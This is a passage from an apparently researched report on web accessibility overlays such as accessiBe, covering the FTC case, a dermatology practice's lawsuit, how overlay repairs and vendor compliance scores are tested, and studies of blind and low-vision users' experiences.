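accessiBe's complaint about testing methods is partly fair. The FTC says it relied on manual tests but doesn't say which browsers or screen readers the testers used, and these can affect what a user hears. accessiBe seems unsure what the methods were, since it refers to those "possibly used". But the complaint doesn't apply to the errors that accessiBe's own staff found, which the company's reply doesn't mention.

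accessiBe also describes the case as being about endorsements and "caveats" to its claims of WCAG conformance, and stresses that the FTC did not challenge its ability to make websites compliant with the ADA. The first part understates the case, because the FTC called the central claim false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The second is literally true, but gives little comfort to public bodies. As the FTC's complaint points out, the US Justice Department's rule on public websites under the ADA uses WCAG at level AA as its standard.

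accessiBe's statement that no customer has ever lost in court is also narrower than it sounds. It covers only cases lost "due to accessWidget not supporting their website's accessibility", and according to Tribeca Skin Center such lawsuits rarely, if ever, reach a verdict. A customer who pays to settle does not count as having lost. PacerMonitor, which tracks court records, lists a case in which the defendant, Urbani Truffles, brought accessiBe in as a third party. Urbani and the plaintiff had reached a settlement in principle by December 2024, and Urbani planned to end its action against accessiBe once the settlement was final.

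accessiBe can point to better outcomes. In accessiBe's *A court's landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget's role in advancing accessibility*, the company describes a lawsuit over a medical practice's website that a federal court in New York dismissed. Even on accessiBe's account, the widget was only one of the measures the court cited. In accessiBe's case study of a furniture brand, the customer credits the support package with finding a lawyer who got the lawsuit dismissed without a settlement payment.

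### The dermatology practice's lawsuit

Tribeca Skin Center, a Manhattan practice with four doctors and twelve other staff, gave the following account in the complaint it filed against accessiBe on 26 June 2024. Its web developers warned in 2022 that repairing the site would be slow and expensive. accessiBe's free scan then listed more than a hundred problems, and in August that year the practice bought a $490 subscription. After it installed accessWidget, the same scan rated the site "Compliant". The practice renewed a year later.

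In January 2024 a plaintiff sued the practice, alleging that its website violated the ADA. When the practice asked accessiBe for the promised legal support, the company sent another report saying that the site conformed, said the claims were invalid and referred the practice to a lawyer who quoted more than $10,000. The practice found another lawyer for $4,000 and paid an undisclosed sum to settle. It then hired a different company, which found dozens of WCAG failures on the website and fixed them by hand. The company charged $3,500, which included a test by a legally blind person.

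The two subscriptions, the lawyer and the repairs cost Tribeca Skin Center $8,480, not counting the settlement payment. The manual repair cost about as much as seven years of accessWidget. The scan may have done as much harm as the widget, because it gave the practice a reason to stop looking for faults.

The practice sued on behalf of all American buyers as well as itself. A second business, Dillon Music, joined the case, and in June 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs add a third, Safe Life Defense, along with new material about the FTC's action, according to Midpage's summary of *Sherwin K. Parikh MD, P.C. v. Accessibe, Inc* (2025). Silktide, another accessibility company, points out that the plaintiffs are businesses, not disabled users. They want compensation for website owners' losses, and the complaint asks for no money for the people who could not use the websites.

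In March 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed most of the claims but let the most important one continue. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), a commentary openly critical of accessiBe, explains the ruling. The judge held that accessiBe's terms of service bound the three businesses. He rejected their claim under New York's consumer protection law because accessiBe sells to businesses, and their warranty claim because the widget is a service, not a good. The surviving claim is that accessiBe broke its contract by promising full conformance with WCAG 2.1 AA and not delivering it.

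The terms also capped accessiBe's liability at six months of fees or $50, whichever was greater. For a $490 subscription, that comes to $245. Under New York law, a company can't rely on such a nominal limit if it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The judge found gross negligence plausible because of the allegation that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site.

At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that accessiBe broke its promise. The judge acknowledged the FTC settlement but gave it no weight. To recover more than the $245, the businesses would have to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct with evidence of their own, such as records of accessiBe's internal tests.

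## How many accessibility faults do the tools correct?

Overlays correct some simple faults, mainly missing alt text and form labels, but leave many of the serious ones in place. The tests so far don't give a repair rate for websites in general, because each covers only one or two sites and they count faults differently. In the most exact count, the best overlay reduced the WCAG failures on a copy of a music festival's website from 26 to 24. Automated tests tend to give much better results for the same kind of product.

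### How to test an overlay

A tester needs a page whose faults are already known. The tester can build a page and plant faults in it, or copy an existing website and audit the copy. The tester then checks the page without the overlay, switches the overlay on and repeats the checks. The second round has to examine the page after the overlay's script has changed it. WAVE, a checker from the American accessibility organisation WebAIM, can do this because it analyses the DOM after the page's scripts and styles have run (WebAIM, 2025).

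A tester who plants faults in a website has a complete list of them, and can record a missed repair even if no software would have detected the fault. But the tester also chooses the mix of faults, which can skew the result. An overlay would score higher on a site with twenty images without alt text and one broken calendar than on a site with twenty broken calendars. A copy of a real website has a realistic mix, but the audit used to list its faults may have missed some.

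Faults that a tool adds need to be counted separately from those it corrects. If a page has 20 faults and an overlay removes 12 but adds 5, the total falls to 13. The lower total looks like a modest success but doesn't show that visitors face five new barriers.

*From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a browser extension, not an overlay, that uses small language models to restyle pages. The test covered ten websites with many violations and ten with a good reputation for accessibility, where any new violation had to come from the tool. In 100 trials, the tool improved the page 24 times and made it worse 20 times, and new violations were if anything more common on the good websites. A public body with a fairly accessible website would want to know how often an overlay improves pages and how often it makes them worse.

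The share of faults corrected also depends on how they are counted. Suppose a site has 100 images without alt text and an overlay describes 99 of them correctly. The overlay has repaired 99% of the individual faults, but the site still fails the success criterion for alt text because one missing description is enough to fail it. Conformance depends on meeting the criteria, though a blind visitor would certainly notice the 99 descriptions.

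### How much of WCAG software can check

WebAIM (2020) estimated that software can detect only 25% to 35% of possible conformance failures. The 30% in Tribeca Skin Center's lawsuit is in the same range, although it refers to WCAG's guidelines rather than possible failures. *CodeA11y* reports from earlier research that automated tools alone often detect less than half of WCAG violations. WebAIM's estimate seems to be about the kinds of failure a page could have, and the *CodeA11y* figure about the violations that pages do have.

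These two ways of counting can give very different answers. In WebAIM's 2025 survey of a million home pages, WAVE found an average of 51 errors per page, of which 29.6 were low-contrast text. A program that checked only contrast would therefore have found about 58% of those errors while covering a tiny part of the standard. This gives companies that sell checkers a reason to prefer a percentage of instances.

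Vendors' raw counts are also hard to compare. AudioEye's *2025 Digital Accessibility Index* (2025) reports an average of 297 detectable issues per page, nearly six times WebAIM's figure for that year. A later AudioEye scan found 56.7 per home page and 62.4 per interior page. AudioEye probably changed what it counts as an issue or which pages it scans. A real fivefold improvement across the web is hard to believe, particularly as WebAIM's average rose to 56.1 in 2026, according to its *tolerating inaccessibility*.

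Checkers give different results for the same pages. *Beyond Checklist Compliance* (2026) cites a comparison of six tools on 13 educational websites that found substantial differences, including for alt text.

Papers also disagree somewhat about false alarms. *CodeA11y* warns of them, but *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) reports that a university teaching team had none when it used axe-core, a widely used open-source checker, to find and fix more than 1,000 issues on over 300 pages. A fault that a good checker reports is therefore probably real. However, axe-core still missed faults that depend on human judgement, and it had trouble with text over a picture or gradient.

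van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, are studying whether language models could take over some of the manual work. Even a perfect WCAG test would miss some of what goes wrong for users. Wanscher and colleagues cite a study of blind people in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems they ran into.

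### Why a vendor's score can read 100%

A score of this kind is normally the number of checks passed divided by the number of checks run. If a scanner can test 15 of the 50 success criteria at levels A and AA, and the page passes all 15, the score is

15 / 15 = 100%

A page that passes all 15 criteria a tool tests could fail 20 of the other 35 without losing a point. Measured against the whole standard, the same result would be 30% passed and 70% not tested.

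When an overlay checks its own work, the scanner may miss the same faults as the repair software, because both may use the same list of known faults. If the list includes missing alt text, the script writes a description, and the next scan finds that the image has one, whether or not it is accurate. This can happen without any dishonesty by the vendor, and it may explain how accessiBe's scan could rate Tribeca Skin Center's faulty website "Compliant".

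An independent checker removes the conflict of interest but not the blind spot. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, six kinds of fault made up 96% of all the errors WAVE found:

| Fault | Home pages affected |
|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% |
| Images without alt text | 55.5% |
| Form fields without labels | 48.2% |
| Empty links | 45.4% |
| Empty buttons | 29.6% |
| No language stated in the code | 15.8% |

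A script can remove five of the six faults by filling in whatever is missing. An overlay that labelled every unlabelled field would considerably lower WAVE's error count, even if some labels were wrong. But the page would be worse than before for a patient whose screen reader announced "Date of birth" at the appointment date field.

AudioEye's index suggests that perfect scores should be rare. None of the 418,177 pages AudioEye scanned passed more than 90% of the criteria its software can test, and only 2% passed 70% or more. Vendors don't all test the same things, so a page that scores 100% with one might score much lower with another.

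### Two websites with planted faults

The best controlled test of current products is by Hartman and Gorichanaz of Drexel University. For *Future Imperfect?* (2026), they built two websites with different layouts, planted a range of WCAG violations in them, and added three AI-powered overlays. They then tested the results with automated and manual methods on a variety of devices and platforms. The variety matters because a repair that works with one browser and screen reader may fail with another.

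The overlays corrected some moderate errors with simple solutions, such as missing alt text and unlabelled form fields, but "numerous severe errors" remained, even on pages that the overlays reported as "100% compliant". The researchers knew which faults they had planted, so they could compare the overlays' scores with the actual state of the pages. In ordinary use nobody has a list of the faults, and website owners have little reason to doubt a score of 100%.

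The split between moderate and severe errors matters more than the total. Suppose the date field on the hospital booking page also opens a calendar that keyboard users can't operate. The page then has five faults, including the untagged PDF leaflet. An overlay might fix three of them by describing the photograph, labelling the field and darkening the grey text, but a patient who relies on a keyboard still couldn't book an appointment.

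An earlier four-page paper by Hartman and Gorichanaz shows most directly how much the result depends on the test. The researchers tried three overlays on two purpose-built websites. Automated tests detected an improvement in accessibility, but the researchers still found major errors when they used a keyboard and a screen reader. Both results were probably correct, because the software recorded the labels and descriptions that the overlays had added, while the researchers encountered faults that the software doesn't check for. The two papers describe such similar set-ups that they may well report two stages of one project, so counting them as independent confirmation of each other would be unwise.

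The main weakness, shared by any test of this design, is that the researchers chose which faults to plant, so the proportion that the overlays repaired can't be applied to a real council or hospital website. They also tested only two sites, though messy code is unlikely to explain a failure on a simple, purpose-built page. The researchers conclude that automated overlays alone cannot reduce legal risk. Their tests support the technical part of that claim, that violations remain, but don't show how a court or regulator would treat those violations.

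Evidence from live public websites is also beginning to appear. For example, *Why Accessibility Overlays Don't Work* (Law Office of Lainey Feingold, 2026) covers US state governments.

### A copy of a festival website

Daniela Kubesch, an accessibility engineer, had already tried overlays on a real website's faults for a master's thesis at Salzburg University of Applied Sciences. The Spanish-language blog post *¿Las capas de accesibilidad sirven para algo?* (2024) summarises the thesis. In *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*, Kubesch describes buying several overlays and adding them to a copy of a music festival's German-language website. The thesis also included a separate study with 21 visually impaired people.

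The technical part of Kubesch's study combined automated and manual tests against WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Without an overlay, the site had 26 violations at level A or AA. Kubesch evidently counted failed success criteria, not single instances, so the site failed more than half of the 50 criteria. With the overlays, two of the failed criteria passed, which left 24 violations. But one overlay used ARIA so heavily that the site now failed two criteria it had met before, which brought the total with that overlay back to 26.

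At best, an overlay cleared 2 of 26 failed criteria, or about 8%. This count is strict, because an overlay could repair most of the images on the site and get no credit, but it is the right one for an owner who expects the site to conform. The total alone isn't enough, because the overlay that left it at 26 still changed which violations the site had.

Kubesch did not press the overlays' buttons during this test, so the result covers only automatic repair, the part about which vendors make their boldest claims. It does not show whether larger text or a different colour scheme would have helped anyone.

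On a music festival's website, an overlay gave the alt text "A close-up of a cat's face" to a black-and-white drawing of a human ear with red circles for sound waves. It described another image as "A group of people in a room", which was accurate but left out the instruments they were all holding, presumably the point of the picture. An automated test would have accepted both descriptions.

An overlay also turned a bold sentence in the middle of a paragraph into a level 3 heading, which interrupted the text. It did more damage to the press page, which originally had two level 1 headings and two level 2 headings. The overlay demoted the level 2 headings to level 3, so the order skipped a level. It also made level 4 headings out of the paragraph's first sentence, another sentence in bold, the links to PDF files and the text of the cookie banner. A screen reader user who jumped from heading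 to heading would have had at least nine stops instead of four, and most of the new ones did not lead to useful content.

One overlay's repair to the site's menu replaced one problem with another. The menu slid in from the right when opened, but its code came after everything else on the page, so screen reader users had to go to the bottom to find it. The overlay moved keyboard users into the open menu and kept them there, which is reasonable. For screen reader users, however, it treated the menu as a pop-up that would close after a few seconds, and the reading position sometimes jumped unexpectedly. On the news page, a number beside each filter showed how many posts it would display, but no overlay explained these numbers to people who couldn't see the layout.

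Kubesch also reports improvements. Some participants could not read text that lay over a picture until the overlay put a black background behind it. This is a respectable repair, since text over pictures is hard to analyse with axe-core. On the press page, screen readers had announced one link only as "Download", and the overlay expanded this to say that the link would open an image download. Some people liked the change, and others were annoyed at having to listen to more words.

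Kubesch's talk covers only one website, which is a small sample, and doesn't break down the results by product. It is useful because the site's faults were accidental, yet the results were close to those of the Drexel tests.

### The more favourable results

The independent test most favourable to a vendor is Egger (2021), *Overlay-Tools als Unterstützung für barrierefreie Websites*, a master's thesis at the Hochschule der Medien in Germany. Egger compared the changes accessiBe, EqualWeb and UserWay made to a test website, using the BITV test, a German procedure for assessing website accessibility. accessiBe removed more errors and barriers for blind people and keyboard users than the other two, and had the best overall score. Egger still concluded that full conformance was clearly not possible, and suggested improvements to the tools.

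Egger based the ranking's seven measures on the vendors' own promises as well as WCAG 2.1, so a high score reflects more than conformance. The thesis suggests that overlays differ considerably in what they repair, and that a bad experience with one product isn't enough to judge them all. The top-ranked product still fell short of the conformance that accessiBe was advertising at the time.

AudioEye's published studies measure how many faults its tools detect, not how many they repair. The company advertises a finding that it detects up to 2.5 times as many issues as other tools. A better detector could even make an overlay's score look worse by finding more unrepaired faults. AudioEye acknowledges in its index that automation "only scratches the surface" and leaves many critical issues undetected.

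Since the FTC's order, accessiBe has had an unusually strong reason to publish a before-and-after test of its tool, but the internal tests that the FTC described had unfavorable results. In its summary of the academic literature, *From Struggle to Success* similarly describes overlays as making immediate but "surface-level improvements" that are often unreliable.

### Comparing sites with and without overlays

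WebAIM's annual survey is the obvious source for a comparison across thousands of websites rather than one or two, but neither the 2025 edition nor WebAIM (2021) has a row for overlays in its published tables. The tables therefore don't support the claim in some online articles that the survey found more errors on sites that use overlays.

One possible reason is that the tables list only technologies found on more than 5,000 home pages. Conffab's *The Impact of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2025) includes a chart from the Web Almanac, an annual survey of how people build websites, showing that accessibility apps were on at most 1.3% of sites in any popularity band in 2022. In a sample of a million, that would be at most about 13,000 pages divided among many vendors, so few products would have passed 5,000.

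A row for overlays in the table wouldn't settle the question anyway, because owners may mostly buy them when their websites are already bad, perhaps after a complaint or a lawyer's letter. Suppose these owners' pages average 80 errors and the overlay removes 20 from each, while pages on other sites average 50. A survey would find 60 errors on pages with an overlay and 50 on pages without, and readers would conclude that overlays add errors, even though every page with one had improved.

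In 2025, WebAIM found an average of 57 errors on pages that used ARIA and 27 on pages without it. WebAIM points out that the pages with ARIA are also more complex, so ARIA need not have introduced the extra errors. Nor does a low error count show that a technology fixed anything. Home pages with OneTrust, a common script for cookie consent, had 36.8 errors on average, about 14 fewer than the average for all home pages. A cookie banner is unlikely to repair form labels, and the organisations that pay for one probably spend more on their websites in general.

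Automated counting is also biased in the overlays' favour. WAVE examines the page after the scripts have run, so it would count every gap an overlay filled as fixed, even when the description was wrong, as with the ear labelled as a cat. Selection makes the tools look worse than they are, and the totals don't show whether that effect is larger or smaller than the bias from automated counting.

How many faults an overlay can correct also depends on how many the site has to begin with. Home pages with .gov addresses averaged 19.6 errors in 2025, compared with 51 for the whole sample. If a government's web team has already written the alt text and labels, an overlay has fewer easy faults left to correct, but it can still introduce new ones.

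A fairer comparison would load the same page twice, once normally and once with the overlay's script blocked, and repeat this across thousands of sites. Both versions would come from the same owner, so differences in budget or age between sites would not skew the results. Roselli did this on a small scale in a talk that appears in Conffab's *Overlays Underwhelm*, using an automated checker to count errors before and after activating an overlay, and concluded that overlays "consistently underperform" in technical reviews. A larger study could show how overlays affect the faults that software can detect, but a person would still have to check a sample of the pages for other faults with a keyboard and a screen reader.

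## What happens when blind and low-vision people use websites with these tools?

Most blind and low-vision people in studies of overlays say the tools don't help them, and a sizeable share have given up on websites because of an overlay. A minority like being able to enlarge the text or change the contrast. The studies are small and rely mainly on participants' memories and opinions. There seems to be no published experiment in which disabled people did the same task on the same website with and without a commercial overlay. It is therefore fairly certain that many blind people have had bad experiences with overlays, but nobody can say how much easier or harder an overlay makes a typical website to use.

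### Why people leave websites with overlays

The fullest account of these experiences is *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara, 2024). The researchers surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people online and then interviewed 12 of them. To reach the right people, they recruited through disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind in the United States, rather than social media. Of the main commercial products, 55% of respondents had come across accessiBe, 45% AudioEye, 36% UserWay and 11% EqualWeb.

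Of the 34 respondents who had used an overlay's features and rated them, 3 called them very effective, 7 somewhat effective, 8 not very effective and 16 not at all effective. CREATE's *Alumni Spotlight* (2024), a summary that Shinohara provided to an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington, describes respondents as "overwhelmingly" choosing the lowest rating, which is a little strong, since 16 of 34 is just under half. However, 24 of the 34 (71%) chose one of the two negative ratings. If the 34 were a random sample of blind and low-vision people who use overlays, the true share would probably lie between 54% and 83%, but they volunteered, so the real uncertainty is larger.

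Twenty of the 47 respondents, or just over 42%, stopped using websites with overlays, according to CREATE. Another summary of the paper says the 20 include people who only visited less often, so 42% is safest as an upper limit on how many left for good. Their most common reason was that the website had become less accessible than it was before the overlay. Others mentioned slow, buggy pages and prompts that interrupted them.

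Interviewees were especially frustrated when overlays blocked them from sites they had to use, such as utility companies' websites. Claimants who struggled with an overlay on a benefits office's website would still have to come back, so a low abandonment rate there would not show that the overlay worked.

Respondents also reported which barriers they had met on websites with overlays:

| Barrier | Respondents (of 47) |
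|---|---|
| Wrong reading order or keyboard focus order | 30 |
| Form fields with missing or wrong labels | 29 |
| Overlay's screen reader conflicting with the user's own | 24 |
| Missing or broken links | 23 |
| Parts of the page that didn't work from the keyboard | 23 |

Of the barriers in the table, only the conflict between two screen readers must have come from the overlay. A missing label may be an old fault that the overlay failed to repair, and users can't tell whether the overlay caused it. The table is therefore good evidence that barriers remain on sites with overlays, but weaker evidence that overlays create them. The figure for labels is still surprising, because form labels were among the overlays' most successful repairs in the tests by Hartman and Gorichanaz. The tools either miss many labels on real websites or supply many wrong ones.

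Interviewees said that when an overlay's "screen reader mode" clashed with their own software, they heard a second voice, lost keyboard shortcuts and were interrupted. Several had come to treat the overlay's button as a warning that the website was probably inaccessible. Some people may therefore leave as soon as they notice the button, before the overlay has helped or hindered them, in which case the abandonment figure partly reflects the tools' reputation.

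Some interviewees benefited from changing the font size or colour contrast. Some also saw promise in updates at scale, presumably because a vendor could fix the same fault on many websites at once. The positive experiences mostly involve the settings panel, while the complaints are mostly about automatic repair and the read-aloud functions. The effectiveness ratings cover all of these together, so they can't show how many people would have approved of a settings panel alone.

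The interviewees knew a lot about websites and technology, and may have had stronger opinions than the average blind visitor. One of them said "We're not the customer" and accused the vendors of selling the fear of lawsuits. It's true that blind visitors don't pay for the tools, but the comment also shows that some participants were judging the industry as well as the software. Members of disability organisations are also more likely than other people to have heard criticism of overlays before they answer a survey.

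### The test of how often people visited

Makati and colleagues also compared how often respondents visited websites before and after an overlay appeared. A summary of the paper reports a significant decrease (Z = 1.9, p = .028, r = .6), but this evidence is weaker than it looks.

The Z and p values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two answers. The test ignores people whose answers didn't change and ranks the rest by how much theirs did. It then adds up the ranks separately for people who visited less often and people who visited more often. If overlays made no difference, the two totals should be roughly equal. Z measures how far apart they are, and p is the probability of getting a gap at least that large by chance.

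The effect size r is normally Z divided by the square root of the number of people in the test, N. This means that

N = (Z / r)² = (1.9 / 0.6)² ≈ 10

Because the published figures are rounded, N could be from 8 to 12. Some researchers count each person's two answers separately, in which case N would represent about five people. Either way, the test seems to use only a small part of the sample of 47, perhaps because most respondents reported no change or skipped one of the questions.

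The p-value also appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect only a decrease. For Z = 1.9, a one-sided test gives p of about .029 and a two-sided test about .057. Researchers can justify a one-sided test if they decide in advance that a change in the other direction would not matter. Here an increase would have mattered, since an overlay that worked should make people visit more often. The two-sided value is therefore more suitable, and it is slightly above the usual threshold of .05.

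With only ten people, one person's answer can also change the result. The ranks from 1 to 10 add up to 55, and a Z of 1.9 means that people who visited less often account for about 46 of this total and people who visited more often for about 9. If one person in the middle of the ranking had given the opposite answer, the totals would have been about 41 and 14, and even the one-sided p would have risen to about .08. The respondents also relied on memory, and they may have visited a website less often for reasons unrelated to its overlay.

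The answers from the 20 people who named overlays as their reason for leaving or cutting back are therefore better evidence than the significance test. None of this shows that visits stayed the same.

### Usability and the 21 participants in Kubesch's study

Surveys rely on people's memories of past visits. For the second part of the thesis on overlays, Kubesch instead had 21 people with permanent visual impairments use websites with overlays and then give their opinions. The study, conducted in the German-speaking countries, used a questionnaire to measure usability, which Kubesch defines as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily people can achieve their goals.

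Kubesch then compared the scores of participants who didn't notice the overlay, noticed it, interacted with it or activated it. Usability was best, and above the study's average, among people who never noticed an overlay, and it fell with each further level of contact. User experience, which also covers what people feel and think before and after using a site, declined similarly. Average usability was between "okay" and "good", below the range considered acceptable. The abstract in *¿Las capas de accesibilidad sirven para algo?* calls both measures "marginal at best".

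Kubesch's talk gives the order of the four levels but not their scores, so the difference between the best and worst could be large or trivial. It also omits the number of people at each level, but with 21 participants divided among four levels, some averages must come from very few people.

The participants' comments explain some of their difficulties. According to Kubesch, 36% of them did not detect any overlay. No whole number of the 21 participants comes to 36%, so the figure may be a share of visits or of a smaller group. One overlay offered its screen reader mode in English, although the website and the overlay were in German. A participant with low vision saw the button with the stick figure but didn't understand what it was for.

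Those who opened a panel often didn't know what to choose. Some overlays had separate profiles for "blind" and "visually impaired" people, and participants were unsure which one applied to them. One asked what to do if several profiles applied. Most found the number of buttons overwhelming, particularly because every product arranged them differently. Another participant, responding to an overlay that turned bold sentences and download links into headings, said that a thousand headings would not help anyone get an overview of a page.

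### Why the falling scores don't prove that overlays were the cause

Participants' own behaviour determined which of the four levels they were in. Someone who finds a website easy has little reason to look for help, but someone who can't read the text or find the menu may try the overlay button in the corner. The second person would probably give the site a lower score even if the overlay had made it slightly better. Lower scores among people who used the overlay therefore don't show that it made the site worse.

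Blind participants may also have been more likely to notice the overlay than those with low vision, because at least one product announced itself to screen readers, while people with low vision had to spot a small icon at the edge of the window. If so, the lower scores at the later levels might partly reflect how difficult the website was for blind people even without the overlay.

The study also can't isolate the effect of automatic repair. In the technical part of the thesis, the overlays changed the page before anyone pressed a button, so participants who never noticed an overlay would still have received its automatic changes. Their better scores could equally mean that the repairs helped while the panel confused people, or that the repairs did nothing. Telling these apart would have required scores from comparable people on the same pages with the overlay switched off.

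The overlays may still have made things worse for some participants. In the technical test, one overlay moved the screen reader's position unexpectedly, and people had specific complaints about the panels. These observations are better evidence of harm than the score rankings because they link a particular function to a particular problem.

### Who would still choose an overlay

After the tests, Kubesch asked the 21 participants how they wanted to use websites in future. Eleven wanted to rely on their own browser or system settings and their assistive technology. Six others wanted an overlay as well, and one wanted only an overlay, so a third wanted an overlay in some form even though the usability results were poor. One person was unsure and two did not comment.

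People who preferred their own settings said these apply everywhere, so they don't have to adjust each website. One did not want to spend half an hour going through a list of options. But some of the six who wanted both had sensible uses for overlays. One sometimes used an overlay to change a single website instead of changing the system settings and then changing them back. Another would try one on a hotel computer, which wouldn't have their own tools, although they expected it to be hard to use. A third thought an overlay might be worth learning on a website they used often.

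The one participant who wanted only an overlay liked the idea of having the same settings on any device. They had not noticed an overlay on any of the test websites, so their preference was based on that idea rather than on having tried one.

Kubesch gives three explanations for the optimism. People who volunteer for accessibility research often have a positive attitude, and they tend to rate new ideas more favourably when the study isn't anonymous. The participants were also eager to explore new solutions. Finally, most websites have accessibility faults, and people who encounter them every day want something that will give them access. On this view, their interest in overlays is due more to the faults in websites than to the quality of the tools.

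If participants were inclined to be generous, as the first explanation suggests, they may also have been generous in the usability questionnaire, and the real scores could be lower. Conffab's excerpt from the thesis mentions interviews with two representatives of overlay companies and two accessibility consultants. The thesis concludes that people with visual impairments are hesitant about overlays but would use them if they improved.

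### Which settings people use

A Slovenian study gives some idea of which accessibility settings would be worth offering. In *Websites Accessibility Options from the Perspective of the Visually Impaired*, Bratina and Kolarič (2024) used a questionnaire to ask 50 blind and visually impaired people to visit and rate the websites of the city of Maribor, its public pharmacies and the national pension institute, all of which offer such settings. The paper doesn't say whether the settings come from third-party overlays, so it is evidence about settings panels in general.

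Thirty-one people gave a valid answer about which option they used. Twelve adjusted the text size, seven had the text read aloud, and six navigated by keyboard alone, which is a way of using a website rather than a panel setting. Three changed the contrast or colours. Link highlighting, pointer size, and text spacing and alignment had one user each.

Even among the 12 blind respondents, four adjusted the text size. The Slovenian definition of blindness includes people with up to 5% of normal vision, so some of these respondents may have had enough sight to read enlarged text. Four of the 12 had text read aloud, compared with three of the 19 visually impaired respondents. These numbers are too small to show a difference between the groups.

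Respondents in the Slovenian study showed little interest in spacing, yet Groves found that text spacing was the panels' main advantage over computers' own settings. Spacing may matter more to people with dyslexia, whom the study did not include. Respondents also had little use for larger pointers, link highlighting or pop-up explanations, all of which are common in panels.

Bratina and Kolarič report that text-to-speech did not support Slovenian, so people chose a Slovak voice, which pronounced č, š and ž correctly. Studies in English would not have found this problem. PDF files and images also caused problems. A public body that serves speakers of a smaller language would need to check that a panel can read that language aloud properly before counting text-to-speech as a benefit.

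When the researchers asked for new options, 76% of the participants gave no answer. The few suggestions included a proper page structure, direct links to forms, and search fields that work everywhere. One respondent wrote that an accessible website needs no extra options because users have their own tools. Most of these are requests to fix the website itself. But the researchers did not compare the websites with and without the settings, and they recruited partly from people they knew.

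### What the opinion surveys add

Other surveys have asked people what they think of overlays overall. Houle's *Study Reveals* describes one that the web design agency Azuro Digital carried out with the American Council of the Blind. Of the 42 people who responded to an invitation in the council's newsletter, 30 were fully blind and 12 partially blind. The table compares their answers with those of Makati's respondents and of the professionals in WebAIM's *Survey of Web Accessibility Practitioners #3 Results* (2021).

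| Survey | Very positive | Mildly positive | No effect or mixed | Mildly negative | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makati and colleagues, 34 overlay users | 3 (9%) | 7 (21%) | – | 8 (24%) | 16 (47%) |
| Houle, 42 newsletter readers | 1 (2%) | 0 | 11 (26%) | 12 (29%) | 18 (43%) |
| WebAIM, 676 practitioners | 22 (3%) | 188 (28%) | – | 216 (32%) | 250 (37%) |

The negative answers in the three surveys come to 71%, 71% and 69%. The figures are close partly by coincidence, because the surveys asked different questions. Houle's respondents could call overlays harmful, while the other two surveys asked only how effective overlays were, and an overlay that does nothing is ineffective but harmless. Houle's respondents also had a middle option, which a quarter of them chose.

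Houle concludes that overlays "overwhelmingly harm website accessibility", but the survey collected opinions and did not examine any websites. Houle doesn't say how many people received the newsletter, or whether respondents had to have used an overlay. Readers who had trouble with one were probably the most likely to reply. Azuro Digital sells accessible web design, so it gains when clients pay for manual repairs. The result is still hard to dismiss completely, because if overlays regularly helped blind people, more than one of the 42 should have called them helpful.

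WebAIM's survey of people who work in web accessibility dates from January 2021 and is now mainly of historical interest. Nearly half of the respondents described themselves as accessibility experts, consultants or leads. Overlays are supposed to make their work unnecessary, but these respondents also have more experience of judging websites than most people. WebAIM reports that 67% of responses were negative, but its counts add up to 69%.

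About 29% of the practitioners had a disability, and 72% of these gave a negative rating, a slightly higher share than in the whole group. But disabled practitioners had the same professional interest as the others, and they don't represent ordinary disabled visitors either. The question was about tools that "automate accessibility changes", which suggests automatic repair more than a settings panel.

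A larger survey had more mixed results. In *Web Accessibility Survey, Learning from Communities with Disabilities*, Paisley describes more than 1,200 responses to a questionnaire by Americaneagle.com, a web company that also sells accessibility services. On a scale from 0 to 5, 30% rated their experience with overlays 0 and 5% rated it 5. About two-thirds gave ratings in between, but Paisley doesn't say whether those were mostly low or high.

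The questionnaire grew out of an online forum for blind people, and other forums, including those for cerebral palsy, autism and Parkinson's disease, also took part. This makes it the only one of these surveys that deliberately reached several disability groups outside the accessibility profession. However, Paisley doesn't break down the ratings by disability. A screen reader user could plausibly give a score of 0 and someone who wanted animations to stop a score of 4, and the published figures would not show the difference.

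### A fairer comparison

Researchers could give participants three versions of the same hospital booking page: the original, the original with an overlay, and one with repaired source code. Each participant would make a similar booking on every version, in random order so that practice didn't favour any of them. The main result would be how many people booked the right appointment. Recording how long they took and whether they needed help would also be useful.

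Even a good experiment can be too small. When comparing the original page with the overlay, only people who succeed on one version and fail on the other provide evidence of a difference. If five people failed only with the overlay and nobody failed only without it, the two-sided p-value would be

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

If six participants failed a task only with the overlay on, and none failed only with it off, an exact sign test would give a two-sided p-value of 0.031. A study with 15 participants could therefore detect an overlay that blocked 40% of them, but would almost certainly miss one that blocked 10%. Researchers would need about 60 participants to expect six such failures at a rate of 10%.

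Recruiting that many people should be possible. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) drew 1,780 valid responses in July and August 2026, although a questionnaire takes less effort than a series of test bookings. A public body could also switch its overlay on for a random half of visitors and compare how many in each half finished a form. But a website generally can't tell who is using a screen reader, so unless visitors volunteered that information, everyone else's results might hide any effect on disabled visitors.

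Neither accessiBe nor AudioEye seems to have published a controlled comparison showing that disabled people complete more tasks with its overlay than without it. Vendors have the websites, software and money to run such a test, but the lack of a study doesn't prove that the results would be bad.

New tests would also bring the evidence up to date. The studies by Makati and colleagues and by Kubesch ended before accessiBe announced its new engine in December 2024. Better recognition of menus and buttons might have removed some of the wrong labels that people reported, but it would not stop a second voice from talking over a person's own screen reader.

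### The people these studies left out

The user studies mostly recruited people who already have assistive technology and know how to use it. They probably reached few older visitors or people with slight sight problems, because these people rarely belong to an organisation for the blind or read its newsletter. Vendors defend the settings panel as useful to this group, but none of the studies tested whether they would notice the button, understand the panel or read more easily after using it.

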